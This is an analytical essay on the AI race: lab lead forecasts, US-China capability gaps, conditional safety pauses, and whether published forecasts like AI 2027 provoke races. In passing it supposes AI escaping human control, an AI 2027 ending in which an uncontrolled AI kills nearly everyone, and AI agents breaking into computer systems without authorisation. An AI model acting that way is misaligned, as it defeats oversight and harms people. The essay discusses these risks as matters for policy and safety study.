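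Suppose Anthropic needs five months to make that argument. If a forecast puts the nearest competitor 10 to 14 months behind, Anthropic must wait the five months. If the forecast puts the gap at two months, Anthropic has no such duty. If the forecast ranges from 2 to 14 months, Anthropic lacks clear evidence of a lead and again has no duty to wait, even if the real gap is 12 months. A clearer forecast could therefore require Anthropic to delay when a vaguer one would not.

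Anthropic needs clear evidence to begin a delay, but it may end the delay as soon as it no longer believes it has a lead. A rumour of a rival's breakthrough might be enough to end it, so a rival that wanted Anthropic to keep waiting would have a reason to make its own progress look slow.

Anthropic keeps some safety commitments even in a close race. It promises to match or exceed its competitors' precautions, and to delay until it can, if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. The promise doesn't apply if even one competitor is so secretive that Anthropic lacks this evidence. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and it keeps other safety plans that don't depend on rivals.

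| Promise | Accurate forecast: rivals are far behind | Accurate forecast: a rival is close |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Keep competing | Stop and help, if OpenAI trusts the rival |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | No change | No change until the rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, then OpenAI may relax its own |
| Anthropic's policy | Delay until the safety argument is strong | No duty to delay, unless every close rival is demonstrably careful |

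On learning that a rival is close, OpenAI would have to stop competing under its charter, whereas Anthropic would no longer have to wait. Anthropic's policy is closer to the race models, in which a leader that can see it is comfortably ahead keeps more of its precautions. But Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. A company in that position has to rely on its own judgement, and its commercial interest will usually favour the interpretation that lets it continue.

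### The measured gap between American and Chinese models

The gap politicians discuss most is between the United States and China. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. On a related gap, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were four to eight months behind closed ones. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the best American model it tested solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best.

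These estimates predate the strongest models of late 2026, but China still trails. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, writes that benchmarks of general capability always put China months behind, and that Epoch's index shows China nowhere close to catching up.

Other reports from the same months give a different impression. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, quotes the scholar Samm Sacks calling the gap "narrow and fragile". In July, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third on the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis's index. By mid-September it was ninth, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released new models.

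Both impressions can be correct, because the gap depends on when someone measures it. Suppose the best American score on some index is 100 in January, 104 in May and 108 in September. A Chinese model that scores 104 in August is three months behind, since an American model first reached that score in May. If no Chinese company releases anything better by December, the lag will be seven months. An analyst who measures just after a Chinese release will therefore find a smaller gap than one who measures just after an American release.

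The estimates also measure different things. The British figure compares open with closed models. Most leading Chinese models are open, but so are some American ones, so the figure is only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. CAISI reported the share of tasks solved, which can't be converted into months without knowing how fast that share has been rising. An index that averages many tests can hide a large gap in one field, such as hacking, that matters more to a government than the average does.

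None of these organisations can regularly test companies' unreleased models. If American companies hold models back longer than Chinese companies do, comparing public releases makes the American lead look smaller than it is.

The gap between American and Chinese AI would look wider to a forecaster who measures inputs such as computing power than to one who compares models. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that democracies had a substantial lead in computing power, but that Chinese labs were "not far behind" in how intelligent their models were. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Someone who expects computing power to decide the next few years will forecast a growing American lead, while someone who extrapolates from recent models might forecast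 a steady one. The second forecaster may be right, since the analysts who expected the first Soviet bomb too late had relied on inputs.

### The DeepSeek shock

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI's o1. A week later Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost almost $600 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss by any company up to that time.

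Investors had learned that a Chinese company had reproduced OpenAI's most important recent advance within months, despite American controls on chip exports, and had published the weights for anyone to use.

DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, cost about $5.6 million. Many people misread that figure, which left out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips. They compared it with the total budgets of American companies and concluded that advanced AI no longer needed much computing power. Amodei argued at the time that V3 matched American models seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the usual yearly fall in prices. By his account, DeepSeek was about where a careful forecaster would have expected it to be.

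The cost figure for V3 had also been public since late December. Experts discussed it, but the market fell only after DeepSeek's app had reached the top of the American download charts, when every investor could see that other investors had noticed. Making the information common knowledge seems to have mattered more than the information itself. However, R1 could reason in a way that V3 could not, so investors may also have been reacting to a new capability.

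The companies responded to DeepSeek's R1 by speeding up. Altman welcomed the new competitor and said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Investors took R1 as a sign that companies would need fewer chips, but the companies decided to buy more, and within two weeks Alphabet and Amazon had announced much higher investment for 2025 than for 2024.

President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry, and Amodei used the episode to argue for stricter export controls. In April the US government began to require export licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but it relented in July. Officials also became more interested in measuring AI capabilities. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee in June that his company had tested DeepSeek's models. He also welcomed the news that CAISI would lead unclassified evaluations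 of AI from China and other adversary countries.

The reaction to DeepSeek's R1 doesn't prove that news of a small gap speeds up a race, because R1 was also a product. It was cheap, good and free to download, and it would have taken customers from OpenAI even if everyone had forecast it a year in advance. Alphabet and Amazon had also been raising their investment before anyone outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek. To isolate the effect of the information, we would need a case in which companies learned that a rival was close but the rival sold nothing, or in which the rival's product arrived exactly as forecast. Neither has happened among AI companies so far, because they usually learn that a competitor is close when it releases a model and starts winning their customers.

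A good public forecast in 2024 might have reduced the shock without weakening the competition. Investors would have known what the $5.6 million covered, and officials would have had months to think about export controls. But OpenAI might have moved up its releases sooner.

### How much slowing down a lead can buy

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Qian quotes, Amodei argued that the lead of American companies over China limits how far democracies can slow down. If they slowed by more than that lead, he argued, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which would not be slowing down, would overtake them.

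If Chinese labs keep advancing at full speed whatever the Americans do, American companies with an eight-month lead could stop completely for eight months, work at half speed for 16, or work at three-quarters speed for 32 before Chinese labs caught up. In each case, they would give up eight months of progress.

An estimate of the American lead is also an estimate of how much time there is for safety work. If the lead is somewhere between three and nine months, a cautious government would plan for three. If a better forecast narrows the range to seven to nine months, the government can slow down for up to seven months instead of three. If the forecast narrows it to three to four, the plan stays the same. A planner who assumes the worst can therefore only gain time for safety work from a clearer forecast. A planner who had assumed six months would have to cut back if the range narrowed to three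 to four.

The assumption that Chinese labs would keep their pace may not hold. The Associated Press reports that the United States accuses Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation", which means training a model to imitate another model's output. If distillation accounts for much of their progress, slower American releases would slow them too, and the lead would last longer than the arithmetic implies. The gap between released models doesn't measure how fast the follower would progress on its own.

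In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, Amodei called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct." He also expected both sides to keep pushing the technology forward unless there was very strong evidence of danger. Forecasts of risk, rather than forecasts of rivals' progress, could therefore change minds in Washington and Beijing.

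According to the news agency ANI, his September essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators would shorten the detection lag in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, but only between companies that accept them. ANI reported no Chinese company agreeing, so the evaluators would help American companies use their lead over Chinese companies to slow down together, but would not show how large that lead was.

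He also wanted to enlarge the lead, and wrote that keeping it as large as possible would give democracies "the breathing room we need". Qian objects that nobody has said when it would be large enough. On a trip to Washington, she spoke to several people who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down. She asked them how big it would need to be, and none had a clear answer. She thinks that in practice they treat a larger lead as always better.

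If she is right, no forecast could trigger a slowdown. Someone who has decided that a six-month lead is enough can slow down on learning that the lead is eight months, but someone who hasn't decided how much is enough will want ten. Trying to gain enough of a lead to slow down can also mean racing, since one way to widen the lead is to develop American AI faster, including by using AI to improve AI.

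Qian argues more broadly that measurements consistently showing an American lead haven't calmed the fear of losing it. When benchmarks show China behind, people point to something else that might let it catch up. She lists six such arguments, three about what goes into AI (talent, electricity and data) and three about what comes out of it (sales, the use of open models, and how widely people adopt AI).

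She thinks the evidence for most of them is poor. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and power can't make up for missing chips. Data from Chinese platforms helps mainly with the first stage of training. She cites an estimate that this stage's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power would fall from 67% in early 2024 to about 7% by late 2026.

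Qian concludes that the problem is psychological, because anxious people pick out the evidence that confirms their fear. That resembles the missile gap, when satellite photographs did little to shrink the American missile programme. But some of the fear is reasonable. Benchmarks miss things, DeepSeek surprised people, and a lead of eight months is weak evidence of where the two countries will be in three years. Qian replies that talent and electricity can't change frontier progress during a slowdown, which is a good answer if the slowdown lasts months but a weaker one if it lasts years.

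We also don't know how frightened Washington would be without the measurements. People who quote benchmarks to resist alarm may already have prevented some overreaction, and nobody would have recorded it. Qian's evidence shows that good news about the gap has not been enough to calm Washington, but the news may still have had some effect.

### Companies that tell rivals where they stand

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure of its own progress. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that all developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), he acknowledged that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this.

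The published figures are logarithms, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next piece of text rose from about 37% to 40% to 47%. Pachocki said that OpenAI began solving open mathematical problems with the model at 0.76, and that it expected further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where that typical probability would be roughly 50%.

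OpenAI told its competitors how far it had got and where it expected the next important gains. The forecast may be more useful to them, since a company that had doubted whether further training was worth the money now knows that OpenAI thinks it is. The release of o1 had a similar effect.

Competitors can't easily work out the gap from these numbers, though. The test data come from OpenAI's internal code, so others can't run their models on them, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders can't verify the results. Pachocki noted that developers use different data and that having a model reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. A third party could partly solve this by testing every company's models on the same secret text.

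The figures were meant to support an agreement. Pachocki proposed common limits that no developer would cross until people could monitor advanced models better, and *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Altman backed him. Under such a limit, knowing the gap between companies would be less dangerous. If everyone had to stop at 0.70, a company at 0.72 that learned of a rival at 0.73 would gain little by cutting its tests to get there first, because the rival would soon reach the limit too. But this depends on developers keeping to the limit, and no other developer had publicly agreed to it when Pachocki made the proposal.

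A week later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the company was making consequential safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". They gave the example of September, when OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what they called a real competitive cost. OpenAI lacked information about its rivals' conduct, which is different from the information it had published about its own capability. It couldn't have learned from perplexity scores in September whether Anthropic or Google was being equally careful.

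Rivals' responses to OpenAI's pauses were mixed. When OpenAI slowed some of its training in August, the PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted it with Meta. After OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model was not aligned well enough, the blogger thezvi argued in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic now had a clear enough lead to hold back its next large models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. This argument applies the reasoning of Anthropic's own policy to a publicly visible lead.

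Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. According to InfoCom, the company said it decided this independently of any security incidents. It may have felt able to wait because OpenAI had slowed down or because it was ahead, or it may have had reasons unrelated to rivals. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may soon find it easier to see one another's conduct, since thezvi reports that they plan to set up a joint safety standards body by early 2027.

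### What Washington and Beijing agreed to tell each other

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss exchanging information, but have publicly agreed on very little. President Trump and President Xi ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The White House then announced that a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for advanced AI, would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It also announced a channel for the two sides to tell each other about serious AI incidents.

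The announcement of the U.S.-China channel for AI incidents didn't specify which incidents would justify an alert or what information each side would pass on, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November, public statements still didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

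Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, said in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America, that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. He thought a likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country without authorisation. An alert could keep the victim from mistaking the break-in for a deliberate attack. But it would also reveal that the other country has an agent capable of the break-in, perhaps an unreleased one, so a government that wants to hide how advanced its models are will be slow to send it.

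*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Sharing test methods reveals less than sharing results, but it still carries some risk, because a good test for a hidden dangerous ability also shows people how to bring that ability out.

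Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither side has explained how it would check the other's compliance. This would be hard even with inspectors, because a commander who approves every machine recommendation in a second is still formally involved.

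No official or expert in these reports accuses the other side of using the talks to gather intelligence, but related concerns do appear. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information, and Trump has made clear he doesn't want to share America's technological lead. The Shenzhen meeting took place during a scandal over alleged Chinese spying connected with Nvidia, which Bessent said the leaders had not discussed. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Washington moved in the same week to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips remotely.

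Bessent saw no conflict between the talks and the competition, saying that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, was less hopeful. He said that China was behind but close enough to believe it could catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. Similarly, in Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard that thinks it can overtake the leader has little reason to accept a pact. With better measurements, Beijing might conclude that it can't catch up or become more confident that it can.

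IFP recommends that the US government use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare verification measures. Neither the incident channel nor an exchange of testing methods is designed for verification. The two governments would first need to make a promise specific enough to check, and by the end of November they had not announced one.

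## Published forecasts of how soon advanced AI comes and what is at stake

Some of the best-known AI forecasts predict that AI will soon be powerful enough to decide which country dominates the others. They contain little about any particular rival's progress. An American official who reads one learns nothing about the latest Chinese model but may still conclude that America must hurry, and a Chinese official may conclude the same about China.

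Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that the story of an AI race is itself risky, apart from any actual race, because it could lead to cutting corners on safety and governance and make conflict more likely. They accepted that the story reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had announced its aim to lead the world in AI. This makes it hard to tell how much a forecast adds to a race already under way.

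### How a forecast could cause a race

The case for racing depends on four claims, which Mateusz separated in a LessWrong post for the research group Convergence Analysis. It must be possible to build an AI that would let one country dominate the world, and it must be good for the United States to be that country. The US must be able to build such an AI soon enough to justify the expense, and racing must still be its best option once other countries have reacted. Mateusz thinks advocates of racing usually argue for the conclusion and take the rest for granted. Someone who thinks each claim is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should think there is about a 41% chance that all four are true. But a government might race on those odds if it regarded losing as far worse than wasting the money.

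A forecast that advanced AI will arrive soon makes speed more valuable now. A country that pauses for six months has plenty of time to catch up if the decisive system is 15 years away, but the pause uses up a third of the time left if the system is 18 months away. A forecast that the winner will dominate everyone else makes losing seem worse, and the race models represent how bad losing is as "enmity".

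In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) give an example in which the US is about to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. The US estimates a 10% chance of losing control of the system if it goes ahead, and a 20% chance that China will build one instead if it holds back. It regards a Chinese superintelligence as equally bad whether or not China keeps control, so it goes ahead. By this reasoning, a government builds whenever its rival is more likely to build than it is to lose control itself.

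Suppose the US and China each think there is a 5% chance that the other will start building superintelligence, and both hold back. Then someone publishes a persuasive forecast that superintelligence is near, that whoever has it first will dominate the world and that the two countries will race for it. Each government expects the other to read the forecast and raises its estimate to 20%, so both start building. The predicted race has begun, although neither country was planning to race when the forecast was published. This can happen even if neither government believes the forecast, as long as each thinks the other does.

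But if the forecast also persuaded both governments that the chance of losing control was 25%, neither would build. The forecast could start a race or prevent one, depending on whether it adds more to their fear of the rival getting ahead or their fear of losing control.

### Aschenbrenner, the commission and *AI 2027*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. According to Lawfare, he expected AGI as soon as 2027. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991, when 292 coalition soldiers and between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of a few months might be decisive if AI began to improve itself quickly. He also thinks nuclear weapons would not protect the loser, because better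 sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and disable them first. He calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful", since a country that broke it could win before the others caught up.

Aschenbrenner thought China was behind but could compete once its Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", by building power plants faster than America and stealing American algorithms. His essay was freely available online, so it may have helped alert the Party to AGI.

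The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body, sent Congress its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) in November 2024, after all 12 members had voted to approve it. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission also wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give AI equipment the defence department's top priority rating.

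Mateusz cites the journalist Garrison Lovely, who noticed that the commission gave no evidence that the Chinese government intended to develop AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Mateusz thinks a government that followed the commission's advice might well start the race the commission claimed to be responding to.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario. Inference Magazine's review summarises the plot. By June 2027 human researchers no longer contribute to AI progress, and by September AI does all AI research, about 50 times faster than today. The US and China each nationalise their efforts, and their companies stop releasing their best models. Most other governments know nothing until a whistleblower talks to a newspaper. The story has two endings, one where America keeps racing and one where it slows down.

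*AI 2027* anticipates the charge that it might cause what it describes. In a footnote quoted in a comment on *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, it denies seeking a self-fulfilling prophecy and adds, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!" Readers can still draw the opposite lesson from the forecast.

### What happened after they appeared

The AI Futures Project reported that almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks. Its members spoke at OpenAI and invited people who work on AI policy to play a war game. Vice President JD Vance told an interviewer in May 2025 that he had read the project's scenario, *AI 2027*. When asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He was evidently thinking about both risks, and the risk of a rival winning made him doubt that he could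 act on the risk of losing control. He didn't need *AI 2027* to worry about China, though, since American fears of losing an AI race to China began in 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

Aschenbrenner's essay influenced investment. Shortly after publishing it, he started a fund that by 2026 reportedly managed over $1.5 billion and invested mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. This was far less than the hundreds of billions that American technology companies were spending on data centres anyway.

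The effect on government policy is harder to show. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT's release, Biden's officials grew more concerned about AGI, and three ideas spread among policymakers: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. The US then concentrated on slowing China by denying it chips. This is good evidence that beliefs about timelines and stakes can influence policy. But the US announced its main chip export controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT and well before Aschenbrenner, the commission or the AI Futures Project published anything. Transformer traces the policy partly to a 2021 report from a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt.

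Katzke and Futerman wrote in December 2024 that the proposal for a Manhattan-style programme had not yet significantly influenced American military or industrial policy. The Trump administration then took a different approach. Sriram Krishnan, one of its AI advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then its senior AI official, said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology. Yet the first line of the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan said that the US was in a race for global dominance. Officials who reject short timelines can talk about racing as readily as those who accept them, so longer timelines would not necessarily end the race.

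There is also a little evidence of this language's effect in China. The scholar Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, and one Chinese participant said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it fits a mechanism that Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh would recognise, in which talk of a race weakens the people on the other side who want restraint.

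One speaker cited in *Nathan Goes to China #3*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, says that *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* "hyperstition" the race, meaning that they help make it real by describing it. This is a conjecture, and China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, counts against it. The plan came out after both publications and, according to Transformer, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence.

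### Why the case for racing may defeat itself

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and examine what else they would imply.

If China understood that an American superintelligence would leave it defenceless, it would have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeded. On this view, the US could race without a serious risk of attack in only three cases. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the US would have nobody to race against. The US might hide its project, but this is considered very unlikely because the project would need so much computing power. Or China might think it could still win, but then the race would be so close that neither side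 could spare time for safety.

Published forecasts undermine the first of these, since China can learn from them what superintelligence could do. The third creates a problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants a large lead because it would allow America to slow down. He writes that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, whereas a two-year lead might leave room for a six-month delay. Katzke and Futerman's argument implies that a lead large enough to be safe is also large enough to frighten China into attacking. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI strategy, similarly argues in AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that nobody can now be confident of winning, and that a side that came to see itself as losing might respond in extreme ways, possibly with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race would make a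 crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

The other two dangers come after the attack. An AI could give a decisive advantage only if it improved too fast for rivals to respond, and that would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Whoever controlled such an AI could overpower their own country's institutions as well as foreign armies, so winning a race meant to protect US democracy could end it.

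In Katzke and Futerman's example, the US considered only a 10% risk of losing control. If it also saw a 10% risk that the race would end in war and a 10% risk that victory would destroy its democracy, its chance of avoiding all three would be about 73%. The 27% risk of failure would be greater than the 20% chance that China would build superintelligence, so the US should now hold back.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back best in every case and contradict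 their text.) With the payoffs as given here, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect.

The argument's weak point is valuing mutual restraint at 10. If it were worth only 3, each government would have to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back. If a government thought that racing alone would bring it safe control of the world, worth 11, it would race whatever it expected its rival to do. The argument is therefore persuasive only to governments that already take the dangers seriously. Mateusz offers another reason for restraint, which applies even if no AI can give anyone a decisive advantage. Two countries might race, arm themselves with AI, and end up in a standoff like the Cold War.

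Katzke and Futerman are also more hopeful about verification than Vaynman and Volpe, whose theory they use. They agree that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail, but they think a project to build superintelligence would stand out, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and no economy would yet depend on it. This argument was more convincing in 2024. Companies now work towards more powerful systems by training successive commercial models in data centres that also serve customers, so it would be hard to tell when an ordinary product becomes a forbidden project. Katzke and Futerman concede that more efficient algorithms would make control harder, and Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms account for at least half of AI progress. A treaty that relied on watching data centres would miss most of this algorithmic progress.

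### Why not keep such forecasts quiet?

If forecasts of a decisive and imminent technology can start races, forecasters might have reason to keep them private. Doing so would also withhold some of the best-known warnings about racing, which appear in the same publications. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, America keeps racing and loses control of its AI, which then kills nearly everyone. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, calls this ending the only realistic path in the scenario. Aschenbrenner says the greatest risks come from a tight race in which both sides abandon caution. Katzke and Futerman build their argument against racing on his claims about military advantage.

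These warnings matter because fear of catastrophe can restrain even rivals who don't trust each other, as in Roussel and colleagues' model. A forecast that persuaded governments only of how much they could gain from advanced AI would be much more dangerous than one that also persuaded them of the risk.

If forecasters stayed silent, they would also leave the subject to people with a financial interest in it. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. In its comments on the 2025 Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. In 2024 a website funded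 by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

Lobbyists would go on making such claims without a careful forecast. Critics can test a published forecast, whereas the claim that a rule would help China "take the lead" is too vague to settle a bet on. The AI Futures Project invited sceptics to bet against its forecast, and one accepted an even bet of $100 that AI would not reach the project's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028.

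Forecasters can also separate their prediction of when AI will be able to do most research from the claim that the first country to reach that point will rule the others. Someone who is confident only about the date could publish it and say that the rest is speculation. Governments would still learn how long they had to prepare, with less reason to think that coming second would be fatal.

### What China wants from AI

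In Katzke and Futerman's example, the US builds superintelligence because it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will. If better evidence about China's aims lowered that estimate below 10%, the US would hold back, even though its view of the danger had not changed.

Much of the public evidence suggests that China's government is more focused on applying AI across the economy than on building AGI. The AI+ Initiative aims to spread AI through China's industries, mainly to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic change. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions general AI but says only that the country will "explore development paths" towards it. The government's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the government is nationalising AI research by mid-2026, but in spring 2026 the publication Transformer found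 no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state effort to build AGI would need.

Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. But Zhipu has raised only about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think AGI will need a body that can interact with the physical world. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers compete in other areas because of the constraints on the industry and the government's priorities. Transformer identifies these areas as efficiency, adoption and physical machines such as robots. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, told The New York Times that it is hard to call this a race because the US and China have such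 different goals.

This evidence is limited because official plans would not mention a secret programme, although a large one would be difficult to hide. Transformer's article also isn't neutral. It draws on a paper its author wrote with ÓhÉigeartaigh, who has criticised race rhetoric since 2018, and Transformer's main funder paid for some of the research and fellowships the article describes.

China may be pursuing a different goal from America's because it lacks the resources for the American one. Kwan Yee Ng, who works for an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for Chinese companies, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. If they obtained the chips or found a cheaper route to AGI, their aims could change within a year. Mateusz thinks an American crash programme might also change them. A useful forecast of China's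 aims would therefore have to include what would change them and the signs of such a change, such as a sudden concentration of computing power under state control.

American officials already have access to most of this evidence, and it hasn't calmed them much. Aims are harder to measure than benchmark scores, and a country that wants to reassure its rival would publish the same modest plans whether or not it meant them. A forecaster with a good record on Chinese policy might be more persuasive, especially one who had also predicted moves that Washington didn't like.

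### How far apart the timelines are

Nobody has produced a clear forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. In a survey reported by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' two figures together imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

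*AI 2027* forecasts that advanced AI will arrive much sooner. In an April 2026 update, three members of the AI Futures Project estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four to four and a half months. If that continued, AI would go from completing two-day tasks to completing year-long tasks in about two and a half years.

The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. The survey defines AGI as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas the early AI Futures milestones concern coding and AI research. An AI could transform its own development years before it surpassed most lawyers and teachers. The earlier milestone probably matters more for a race, because a lead in AI research could grow into a lead in everything else.

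People have also misread the date in *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* tells the story its writers thought most likely, but their median timeline is longer. They explain the difference with the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance of happening. Each probably won't happen, so the most likely story includes none of them. But if they are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one happens, and any of them could delay AI. A government that planned for 2027 because of the title would be hurrying more than the writers' forecast justified.

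Evidence since then could move the forecasts in either direction. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If the experts' forecasts moved closer to those of AI Futures, officials who worry about China would have more reason to hurry, and those who worry about losing control would have more reason to slow down. At present, supporters of a crash programme can cite serious forecasts with short timelines, and opponents can cite serious forecasts with long ones.
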